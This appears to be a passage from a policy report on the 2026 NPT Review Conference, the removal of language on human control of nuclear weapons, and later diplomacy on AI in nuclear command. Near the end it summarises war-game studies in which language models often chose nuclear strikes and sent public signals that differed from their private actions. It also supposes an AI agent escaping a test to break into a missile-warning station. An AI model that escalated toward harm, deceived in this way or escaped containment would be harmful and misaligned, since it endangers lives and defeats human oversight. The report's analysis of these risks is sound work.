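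Russia also got a paragraph removed that week against strong resistance. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep the paragraph, which called on North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Russia replied that the issue was closed, Iran supported Russia, and Viet deleted the paragraph from Rev.4. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes this deletion, and that of a paragraph on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, to apparent Russian objections. Russia could therefore have had the language on human control removed without help from other states.

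The word "alone" remains doubtful. Sethi and Samudra list the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea as the supporters of some version of the language. They add that Cambodia insisted no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. None of these supporters is a nuclear-weapon State, and Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states as a group for refusing even a softened text.

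France, the United Kingdom and the United States were in a good position to defend the sentence, which was weaker than their own 2022 pledge. On 21 May, the day Viet presented the draft without it, the three issued a joint statement that dealt partly with nuclear risk. Flatoff and Kimball report that the statement encouraged all five nuclear-weapon States to hold talks on strategic stability and supported better detection of nuclear tests. Their account does not mention human control. This omission suggests that the three were not trying to save the sentence, though it does not prove that they wanted it removed.

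Flatoff and Kimball, who followed the conference for the Arms Control Association, blame all five nuclear-weapon states. They write that the five, despite their quarrels, "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) claims more narrowly that they forced out any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations or even to pursue discussions urgently. He was harshest on the day the conference closed, when he accused the five of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against states without nuclear weapons, but gave no example, in the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes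 the same campaign against disarmament language.

None of these accounts mentions human control, so they bear on it only by analogy, though the analogy has some merit. According to the United Nations, the passages that Viet removed or weakened between the zero draft and Rev.4 included criticism of growing arsenals, a successor to New START, the dismantling of plants that make material for weapons, and a halt to producing that material. Each would have constrained at least one of the five nuclear-weapon states. The language on human control disappeared in the same revision as the passages on alert levels and data exchange, which also dealt with how nuclear forces operate from day to day.

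But the language on human control would have required nothing new from four of the five nuclear-weapon states, so they had less reason to oppose it than to oppose limits on their arsenals. They also did not agree on every deletion. China wanted the five to renounce first use against one another, so it had no obvious reason to want Viet's passage on the subject removed. "Worked together" may mean only that each government deleted what it disliked and let the others do the same, which would have been enough to remove the language on human control.

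The dispute over the nuclear test ban suggests that an objection from one nuclear-weapon State was not always enough to remove language from the text. The United States tried to remove the language supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Flatoff and Kimball report that it failed because the vast majority of states wanted to keep it. Those states were organized, and the Arms Control Association counted 38 behind a joint statement on the test ban while delegates were debating Rev.1. Nobody reports a similar statement on human control, which most of its supporters had raised as one item among many. They may have given it up more easily, or the opposition may have been firmer than US opposition to the test ban. The first seems to me the safer guess, since even a firm objection is harder to maintain when dozens of governments openly resist it.

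Elbahtimy's explanation, written on 21 May itself, is more general. He describes a heavily cut text, and he thinks removing the call for human control would ease objections from states reluctant to accept binding constraints on military AI. (The call would not have bound anyone, but a government might still fear it as a first step towards a binding rule.) The text was certainly cut, which explains why human control lost its own paragraph. The cuts do not explain why Viet kept the reference to discussions but dropped the one to human control, since "maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons" is also nine words long. Elsewhere in Rev.3 he shortened the text but kept the request, as with the call for states to accept wider IAEA inspections.

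These explanations are compatible unless "alone" means that the other four would have accepted the paragraph. Most likely Russia objected, the other four did not defend the text, and Viet, who was cutting it by half, removed the part with a known opponent and kept the part nobody opposed. The evidence for the Russian objection is secondhand, and the evidence about the other four is their refusal to support the General Assembly's resolution and their apparent silence in New York. Delegations' written comments to Viet, if published, could change this account.

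Sethi and Samudra also suggest that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. This is hard to reconcile with the record, because four of the five had already promised human control freely, which left them little to bargain with. The explanation might apply to Russia, which had made no such promise.

### The last day

On the morning of Friday 22 May, delegates agreed to hold the next review conference in 2031 and adopted a procedural report, section by section. Viet then told them that Rev.4 could not achieve consensus and suspended the meeting for more consultations, according to UN Transcripts' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026).

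Paragraph 15 was the only one in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. In it, the parties would have expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements, called for a prompt return to compliance, and emphasized that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

On its own, the sentence asked little more of Iran than Article II already does, and Iran maintains that its nuclear programme is peaceful. Iran objected to being the only country named in a document that no longer mentioned the attacks on its nuclear facilities, which the United States and Israel had bombed in 2025 and again in 2026. Viet's zero draft had noted the "grave concerns expressed at the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities", but he removed the reference from Rev.1 after the United States opposed it. By Rev.4, the parties would have urged all states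 to refrain from attacking peaceful nuclear facilities, in a passage that did not mention Iran.

Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball anonymously that the United States insisted on keeping the language faulting Iran. Iran refused to accept it and also complained that the text did not condemn the attacks. Viet tried rewording the text and moving paragraphs until about half past four. In remarks to reporters that evening, recorded in UNIFEED's *UN / NUCLEAR WEAPONS NON-PROLIFERATION* (2026), he said he could present a text that one country would block, or adjust it slightly and have another country block it.

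Putting either version forward would have forced a government to object publicly. Viet put forward neither. Rauf writes that China reportedly suggested this course. Viet told reporters at the same press conference that he wanted to stay neutral. When the plenary resumed at about five o'clock, he announced that the conference could not agree on its substantive work and that he would not submit the document for adoption. Some delegations thanked him for not deepening the divisions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Let Us Not Await the Ashes* (2026).

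The American delegate said his government had been ready to join a consensus on Rev.4 and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. Russia regretted that Viet had not put the text forward, and Rauf quotes its delegate as calling the draft "a serious compromise". The two governments agreed on little else, but both were publicly content with a draft that did not mention human control.

Iran was one of several difficulties. Viet told reporters that it would be inaccurate to say that delegates had agreed on everything except one paragraph. South Korea regretted the loss of any message to North Korea, and Chatham House thinks that another dispute might have prevented agreement if Iran had not. Elbahtimy saw widespread indifference to the weakened draft among the treaty's traditional supporters. Removing the paragraph on human control may have added a little to that indifference, but no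 account lists AI among the disputes still open on Friday, nearly two days after the paragraph was cut. Even if Washington and Tehran had settled their dispute and the parties had adopted Rev.4, the text would not have included human control.

Before the conference closed, the United States proposed saving part of the draft by moving paragraphs 37 to 43, on strengthening the review process, into a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal. China answered that delegates could not pick one part out of a package, and Russia also rejected the proposal. Viet concluded that there was no consensus. Chatham House reports instead that Viet made the request and that Russia, China and Iran blocked it. The United Nations' account is more detailed and attributes the proposal to the American delegate.

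These paragraphs included the sessions on the nuclear-weapon States' national reports, so a separate decision would have kept the chance to question the five States about their command systems. It would not have kept the phrase on emerging technologies, which was in the disarmament section.

### Few complaints about AI at the close

The United Nations reports closing remarks by the United States, the United Kingdom, Iran, the European Union, Russia, China, Japan and South Korea, none of which concern AI. Rauf quotes or paraphrases many others, including Austria, Brazil, Canada, Malaysia and South Africa, and also reports no complaint about AI. Both accounts are partial, and some of the full statements may well mention human control. But if several governments had made human control a main grievance, one of these accounts would probably have included it.

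Mexico had the most reason to complain about the removal of the human control language, but the remarks that observers quote from its closing statement concern a different change. Earlier drafts had referred to the catastrophic consequences of the use of nuclear weapons, but after a late edit the parties would have recognized only those of "nuclear war". Mexico said this trivialized the use of nuclear weapons. It also argued that calls for dialogue among nuclear-armed states are not disarmament measures, an objection that applies equally well to the surviving phrase on technology. In its statement after the conference, the New Agenda Coalition asked in general terms why the nuclear-weapon States had not shown more flexibility.

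These governments had lost a great deal else that week, much of it language they had defended for decades. Human control was a recent addition to their priorities, and its removal was no longer news by Friday.

Elbahtimy called the deletion a clear setback on the day it appeared. Sethi and Samudra gave it a paragraph among the conference's significant omissions. The Arms Control Association had reported that AI was added in Rev.1, but it did not mention the removal in its press release, its news report or Kimball's editorial. Chatham House recommended that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss new technologies in the P5 process, along with doctrine and crisis communication, which is roughly what Rev.4 would have allowed.

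Guterres regretted in his closing statement that the conference had fallen short and appealed to states to use every available avenue of dialogue to lower nuclear risks, according to UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). Nakamitsu, his disarmament chief, pointed out that the General Assembly's First Committee can create mandates and said she was already thinking about what to do there later in the year. Mexico's resolution had already put AI in nuclear command on that autumn's agenda.

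## What governments did about AI and nuclear weapons from June to December 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. The five nuclear-weapon States met privately in October and published nothing. On 4 December the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states, none of which attended the meeting, to keep their weapons under human control.

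### Proposals over the summer

Do Hung Viet spoke by video to the Arms Control Association's annual meeting on 2 June, eleven days after the conference closed. According to the association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), he said that governments needed a broader understanding of "risk" and that the growing appeal of nuclear weapons was putting pressure on important norms. A broader understanding of risk could include AI, but the association's summary of his remarks does not mention it.

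Viet also asked the nuclear-weapon States for sustained dialogue, but Russia soon made that less likely. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, rejected Washington's proposed strategic stability talks, saying the conditions for them were "fundamentally lacking". Such talks would have been an obvious place for American and Russian officials to discuss AI in their warning systems.

In July a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome asking governments to act, with help from the companies developing AI, before militaries recklessly integrated AI into nuclear operations. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, discussed the appeal in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He thinks that keeping a human "in the loop" is necessary but not enough, because governments have not agreed on any definitions,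 rules or means of accountability. He adds that the nuclear-weapon States have held no sustained discussions on how each would apply the principle.

Kimball wanted the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also proposed technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers inside command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak might prevent a warning program from raising the alert level of missile forces, whatever probability of attack it calculated. In an October editorial, Kimball (2026) said the five nuclear-weapon States could begin negotiating a binding declaration on human control over nuclear use, along with best practices for AI in nuclear and military systems.

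Such a declaration would have about the same scope as the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, but it would add Russia, France and Britain and turn a political statement into an obligation. It would not by itself address Kimball's concern that software may distort what leaders know and limit the options they consider. The firebreaks and best practices come closer to addressing it, but they are harder to negotiate because each government would have to discuss the inner workings of a system it keeps secret from the others.

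### The Washington summit

Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs. Xi was talking about AI in general, though he had used similar words about nuclear weapons in Lima.

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between them would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

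Both arrangements could help in a nuclear crisis, though neither is a promise about nuclear command. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test and broke into a satellite ground station used for missile warning, the country that owned the station might suspect that an enemy was preparing a first strike. The suspected government could use a working channel to explain quickly what had happened, but only if it knew, and the explanation would help only if its rival believed it.

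The summit achieved much less on nuclear weapons themselves. The White House said Trump had argued for arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention this. Kimball calls the summit another missed opportunity and reports no renewal of the Lima promise.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are more hopeful about combining the two subjects. In Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published in November, they suggest that governments might find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear forces than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. They have started a project to look for measures that both Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept. The September summit partly supports their view, since the presidents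 agreed to talk about AI but could not agree to talk about arsenals. However, this does not show that they would discuss AI in their arsenals.

### The five nuclear-weapon States in New York

Officials from the five nuclear-weapon States held an unannounced meeting in New York in the week of 5 October, the latest round of the P5 process. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), which draws on several anonymous diplomats, reports that the meeting aimed to improve the five governments' understanding of one another's nuclear doctrines and postures. When the article appeared in November, none of the five had publicly said what they had discussed or whether they had agreed on anything.

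AI may or may not have come up. In April France, which chaired the process, had listed its topics: measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing material for weapons, the test ban, and strategic stability. The list did not name AI, though the first and last topics are broad enough to include it. If the parties had adopted Viet's last draft in May, the five could now cite this meeting as one of the "discussions" on emerging technologies mentioned in the draft, and no one outside the meeting could disprove the claim.

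The format also limits what the P5 process can produce. The five states have met this way since 2010, but infrequently and never at the level of heads of state. Some rounds bring together deputy ministers and others only technical experts. Experts could usefully compare how their militaries test AI in warning systems, but only their leaders could make a new political commitment.

The mood that week was poor. At a public event at the UN on 8 October, the American official Christopher Yeaw repeated the charge that China had secretly tested a nuclear device in 2020 and made a similar charge about Russia. Several diplomats who watched called his presentation "confrontational".

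### The General Assembly's autumn session

The P5 meeting took place on the sidelines of the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Assembly's 2025 resolution had put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for the 2026 session, so Mexico and its partners could use that item to propose a second resolution. It is uncertain whether the session produced a new resolution or whether any nuclear-armed states changed how they voted, but this uncertainty does not mean that the committee did nothing.

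The first votes to check are those of China, which abstained in committee in 2025, and the three Western powers. A Chinese vote in favour would be the clearest shift in position by a nuclear-weapon State since Lima. If the sponsors wrote more about the benefits of AI and the Western powers still voted no, the reason they gave in 2025 would look less convincing.

### A diplomat's account and a proposed working group

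Julia Elizabeth Rodríguez Acosta works on disarmament at the UN mission of El Salvador, an original sponsor of the 2025 resolution. In an October article for *Arms Control Today*, written in a personal capacity, Rodríguez Acosta (2026) counts 26 national delegations that raised emerging technologies and AI in the general debate, while WILPF named 19. In the committee on disarmament, about 30 of more than 70 general statements dealt with emerging technologies, AI, nuclear command or human control.

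She also reports details of the private talks that are not in the public record. Several delegations complained, including in closed consultations, that Viet's successive drafts did not adequately reflect the subject, and delegates told her they were disappointed when the reference to AI was dropped. So supporters of the language on human control did object, but she does not say how hard they pressed or whether any of them made it a condition for accepting the document. She attributes the loss to the political reluctance of "some states-parties", which she does not name.

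Rodríguez Acosta's main proposal is a working group on emerging technologies within the NPT. Its members could clarify what they mean by human control, and where they see risks and benefits, without agreeing on recommendations. She admits that tensions among governments may make a new group hard to create. As a fallback, she suggests dedicated sessions at the preparatory meetings, with outside experts and help for delegations that lack technical staff. She also proposes that the parties discuss AI together with cyber, quantum and space technologies, since military systems combine them.

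She has seen such a group fail. In 2024 and 2025 she chaired a working group on emerging technologies in the UN Disarmament Commission, a body that deliberates but does not negotiate treaties. The group discussed human control, AI and autonomy, and the commission considered a report by Guterres that covered AI in nuclear command and early warning. The group was meant to run for three years, but in 2026 the commission could not agree on its agenda, so the group never finished its work and made no recommendations.

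A working group that cannot adopt anything is easier for reluctant governments to accept, but it gives them little reason to compromise. It would probably be most useful for settling what terms mean. In 2025 delegates disagreed over the phrase "meaningful human control", and they would save time in a future negotiation if they knew beforehand what each government meant by it.

### Geneva

The Geneva-based UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a permanent centre on AI, peace and security in the summer. On 20 October, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced further plans, including a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, due to open on 22 October. He warned that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

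Geiss saw the problem in early warning, reconnaissance and information gathering. As AI spreads through these tasks, he said, it becomes difficult to tell at what point people lose control. A promise that covers only the final decision does not resolve this.

Geiss said all five nuclear-weapon States gave the centre money. This is surprising, given how the United States and Russia had voted in the Assembly in 2025. Governments that reject UN rules may still want to fund research and join discussions, since doing so doesn't commit them to anything. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, and the only product he described in any detail was a set of voluntary guidelines for industry.

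The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who have discussed autonomous weapons for years, ended their 2026 talks in Geneva in November. They agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrain such weapons, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their final declaration did not settle whether binding negotiations would follow, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

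That convention covers conventional weapons, so it is not the right forum for regulating how a state orders a nuclear launch, but it is still relevant to the danger of entanglement. Kimball points out in his September editorial that autonomous weapons could attack sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. A rule requiring human approval of each target would reduce that danger somewhat, even if it didn't mention nuclear weapons.

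### The prohibition treaty's first review conference

The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December. Mexico had kept up its campaign beforehand. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto spoke at a forum before the conference about the risks of integrating AI into nuclear weapons systems. Participants at the forum also heard that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis.

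In their final declaration, the parties warned that using AI and other new technologies to detect attacks or run nuclear command networks "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". They called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story. The warning explicitly covers early warning systems, which Viet did not mention in his paragraph on human control. He also did not say who should act on his call.

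The declaration adds no new governments to the debate. All parties to the prohibition treaty also belong to the NPT, and they had asked for the same thing in April and in their own 2025 declaration. The conference drew nearly 150 countries (75 parties, 26 signatories and 46 observers), but observers do not endorse the declaration by attending.

All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that it had influenced them anyway. She cited a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that widened compensation for test victims. Neither example concerns AI or how a government operates its nuclear forces.

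### What each forum can do

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Nuclear-armed states | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review process | 191 parties | Consensus in practice, though the rules allow votes | Five | No agreed text on AI |
| General Assembly and First Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority votes; disarmament resolutions do not bind | All nine | AI in nuclear command on the autumn agenda |
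| UN Disarmament Commission | All UN members | Consensus | All nine | No agreement on an agenda |
| P5 process | The five nuclear-weapon States | Agreement among all five | Five | One known private meeting after May; no published result |
| US–China channel and dialogue | Two governments | Agreement between them | Two | Announced in September |
| UNIDIR forum | Governments, companies and researchers | No power to bind states | All five nuclear-weapon States fund the centre | Announced in October |
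| Conventional weapons convention | Its parties | Consensus | All but North Korea | More talks on autonomous weapons |
| Prohibition treaty | 75 parties, plus observers | Agreement among its parties | None | Call for human control on 4 December |

Governments can most easily adopt strong language where the nuclear-armed states are absent or can be outvoted. But only those states can change their nuclear command systems, and they prefer to meet privately or in forums where each of them can block a text. The General Assembly comes closest to allowing both strong language and the participation of these states. All nine have to vote in public or visibly avoid voting, and none has a veto there, so a resolution's sponsors can learn who opposes it and why.

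Neither the P5 process nor the NPT includes India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and the September agreement involved only the United States and China. None of the three would cover a crisis like the one between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

### The next NPT meetings

The NPT parties will hold preparatory meetings in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, and their next review conference in 2031. Until 2028 they have no formal NPT meeting at which to raise AI.

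When they return, they may be less willing to wait for consensus. Oliver Meier of the European Leadership Network suggests that future chairs consider a vote, which the rules already allow. Meier (2026) reports that the president of the 2022 conference had been "tempted" to call one. Viet told a webinar in August that preserving consensus was "paramount", but that he had also raised the idea of deciding on parts of the text separately.

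A separate decision on human control could probably win two thirds of the votes. But it would also let other governments pick the subjects they liked, and Meier worries that the nuclear-weapon States would use this to play down disarmament. A vote would not oblige the outvoted governments to change anything. It would produce another text like the 2025 resolution, except that this one would come from the parties to the treaty.

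Supporters of human control also have to decide who will lead work on the subject. The Stockholm Initiative submitted the most thorough paper on emerging technologies, but Meier writes that the group has since "fallen into disrepair". He mentions a newer group, Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Conflict, which works to prevent accidental and unintended nuclear use and could take over the topic. Whoever takes it over need not start from the weak phrase in Viet's last draft. The New Agenda Coalition, which includes Mexico, has said it does not accept that draft's disarmament language as a new baseline, so its members can return to the paragraph of 6 May.

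## What the deleted paragraph would and would not have changed

If the parties had adopted the human control paragraph in Viet's draft of 17 May (Rev.2), they would have agreed that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons and called for talks meant to lead to measures on AI. But no nuclear-weapon State would have had to change how it detects an attack, plans a strike or sends a launch order. A leader could have met the standard of human control by approving a computer's recommendation that he had no way to check.

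### What the text covered

Only an unofficial source, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, gives the full wording, but Elbahtimy quotes part of the same sentence, which makes the rest more credible. Viet kept the narrower scope of Rev.1, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, and also kept the language welcoming the nuclear-weapon States' own statements.

He changed the purpose of the proposed talks from building confidence to "agreeing measures" against the risks. The new wording was slightly stronger because a delegate could have asked later which measures the talks had produced.

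A state that promises human control could mean at least three things.

| Promise | What the state would have to do | Rev.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Use no nuclear weapon unless a person with authority orders it | Covered |
| Independent checking | Give that person the evidence, time and separate sources needed to test what a system reports | Not stated, though "effective" leaves room to argue for it |
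| Exclusion of AI | Keep AI out of warning and planning | Not covered |

Authorisation rules out a machine that fires missiles by itself once its sensors register nuclear explosions. It allows almost everything short of that.

The paragraph's wording allows two readings. It could be read as requiring independent checking of warnings, because someone who cannot judge whether a warning is true hardly has "effective" control over the response. But a government could answer that its president holds control by law, and that the parties had said nothing about the quality of his information.

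No published account mentions a delegation that wanted to ban AI altogether. Such a ban would be hard to write because negotiators would have to distinguish a new program that classifies satellite images from an old one that filters noise from the same sensors' data.

### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where officers monitored the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

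In later interviews he gave his reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radar operators had seen nothing. He also admitted he had not been certain. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

Petrov could doubt the warning because he knew how many missiles the computer had counted, how new the system was and what a different kind of sensor showed. If a program had merged all this into one line reading "attack, high confidence", he would have had much less information to judge the warning by.

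Petrov's job was to assess and report, and people above him would still have had to decide how to respond, so the case does not show that his judgement alone prevented a war. Much of the detail comes from his own recollections. One officer's good judgement also does not indicate how often others would doubt the warnings on their screens.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

A hypothetical example, whose figures are not estimates for any real system, shows why the extra information matters. Suppose that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, and that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a serious false alarm once in ten years. Over 10,000 years there would be 10 attacks, 9.9 alarms about them and 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms (9.9 out of 1,009.9) would be real, even though the system detects nearly every attack, because false alarms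 are so much more common than attacks.

The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

| Case, over 10,000 years | Alarms from real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| A second, independent sensor confirms the alarm | 9.8 | 10 | About 50% |
| A crisis makes attack 100 times likelier | 990 | 1,000 | About 50% |

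If the second sensor confirms 99 per cent of real attacks but only 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms, its confirmation raises the chance that an attack is real from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. That is a much larger increase than a tenfold cut in false alarms would achieve. But this works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If one hacker or one error in training data can cause both to fail, the second adds little.

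Suppose a president sees only a program's one-line summary of the satellite and radar data, giving a 97 per cent probability of attack. The summary omits what he would need to judge that figure: how often such warnings have been wrong, what probability of attack the program was using before the alarm, and whether the satellites and radar could share a fault. His officers may not know either if they also see only the program's output, and nobody could reanalyse the raw data in the few minutes available. He can refuse to launch, but he has no evidence on which to base a refusal, and if he gives the order, the state has still kept its promise.

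Defenders of current practice would object that leaders do not work from a single line, since American warning crews, for example, compare the satellite and radar data themselves. This is a safeguard as long as the crews can see the separate sources. But under Rev.2's wording, a government could have replaced the crews with software and still claimed to maintain human control.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

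People often fail to check a machine's advice even when they can. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it responded to 97 per cent of those events. Students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted fully reliable instruments in front of them.

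Students are a poor substitute for missile-warning officers, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found similar errors among professional pilots in a simulator. Some pilots later remembered corroborating signals that had never appeared. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People who knew a little about AI, as most political leaders probably do, were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those who knew least were slightly averse to it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

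None of these experiments involved stakes close to those of a nuclear warning. A president might distrust a machine far more when millions of lives depend on the answer, or might rely on it more because he has no time for anything else. The pilots' results suggest that training and clear responsibility help. Governments could have compared their practices on both in the talks Viet proposed.

### Language models in simulated crises

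Language models add a different risk, because they can recommend a course of action as well as assess data. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

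Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne attributes this to a rule that sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, though some of his footnotes describe these moves as GPT-5.2's own choices. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

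GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, and that other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a military that tested such a model only without a deadline could wrongly conclude that it was cautious.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and found much less nuclear use. It turned 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation, into multiple-choice questions. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

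The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Payne counted games with at least one nuclear strike, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independent of earlier turns, would choose it at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up of Payne's games, which had winners, opponents who could escalate in return, and instructions that made one of the two leaders inclined to take risks.

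For an official receiving advice, the inconsistency in the answers may matter more than the averages. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would see a firm recommendation, unaware that asking again might produce a very different one. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the states' real doctrines.

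Even the language of a question can change a model's answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, put nine models in a fictional crisis in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary. The rules made a nuclear launch an immediate win, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to a real crisis, but the difference between languages is still troubling.

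These simulations can't show how a real command system would behave. Warning software is more likely to be a program trained on sensor data than a chatbot, and there is no public evidence that any state uses a language model to recommend nuclear strikes. Real advice would also pass through officers, lawyers and ministers, and the games include none of them. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so they can't tell whether experienced officials would have been calmer or more consistent.

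Payne's models also acted as leaders, which both the Lima statement and Rev.2 would rule out. His results therefore directly support the promise of authorisation. They support independent checking only if models behave similarly when advising a person, which is plausible but which his games did not test.

### A norm that would have cost little

The call for human control named no state, but among the NPT parties it could apply only to the five nuclear-weapon States, since only they have nuclear weapons. Adopting it would have turned their separate statements into one norm that all five had accepted in the same words.

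All five, including Russia, had already made some kind of statement. The newsletter article *Messages from Moscow* (strategicsimplicity, 2026) quotes the national report that Russia submitted before the conference. In it, Russia said that its president decides on the use of nuclear weapons and that the country ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". Russia called this approach constant "against the backdrop of technological progress". The quoted passage does not mention AI, but it is a public promise of human control, arguably wider in scope than Rev.2.

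The statement makes it less likely that Russia's reported opposition arose because the parties would have been welcoming other governments' promises when Russia had made none. It fits better with the report that Russia called the reference unnecessary, since a government that has just given an assurance in its own words may see no need for another. Before the conference, strategicsimplicity hoped for the same reason that human control might become an area of agreement.

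Critics can counter that a promise requiring no sacrifice probably changes nothing. Supporters can reply that a shared promise is harder to drop, and that the talks were new and might have required more of states than the promise. In the same national report, Russia argued that greater transparency does not automatically reduce strategic risks and could increase them.

Paragraph 92 of Rev.2 would have supported the talks. In it, the parties would have welcomed a commitment by the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss their national reports in person with all the other parties. A delegate could have used those discussions to ask Russia what "decisive" involvement means.

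There are good reasons to doubt that the deleted paragraph would have changed much. Meier quotes Viet as saying after the conference that some nuclear-weapon States did not even want to reconfirm past commitments, let alone carry them out. The paragraph's supporters can only answer that a government finds it easier to avoid a question when it has never agreed to the text the question is based on.

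### Verification and definition

No state could have verified that another was keeping the promise. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program starts the launch sequence. An inspector would need to examine software, communication links and procedures that governments keep secret so that enemies cannot exploit them. A programmer could change the software after the inspector left. Even full access would show only that the system waits for a human order, not whether the person giving it exercised any judgement.

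States have made unverifiable promises about nuclear weapons before. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other, although neither could check that the other had complied, and either could restore the targets within minutes. Viet still listed "non-targeting" among the risk reduction measures in paragraph 58 of Rev.2. Such a promise can give a country's own officers and legislators a rule to cite when someone proposes breaking it.

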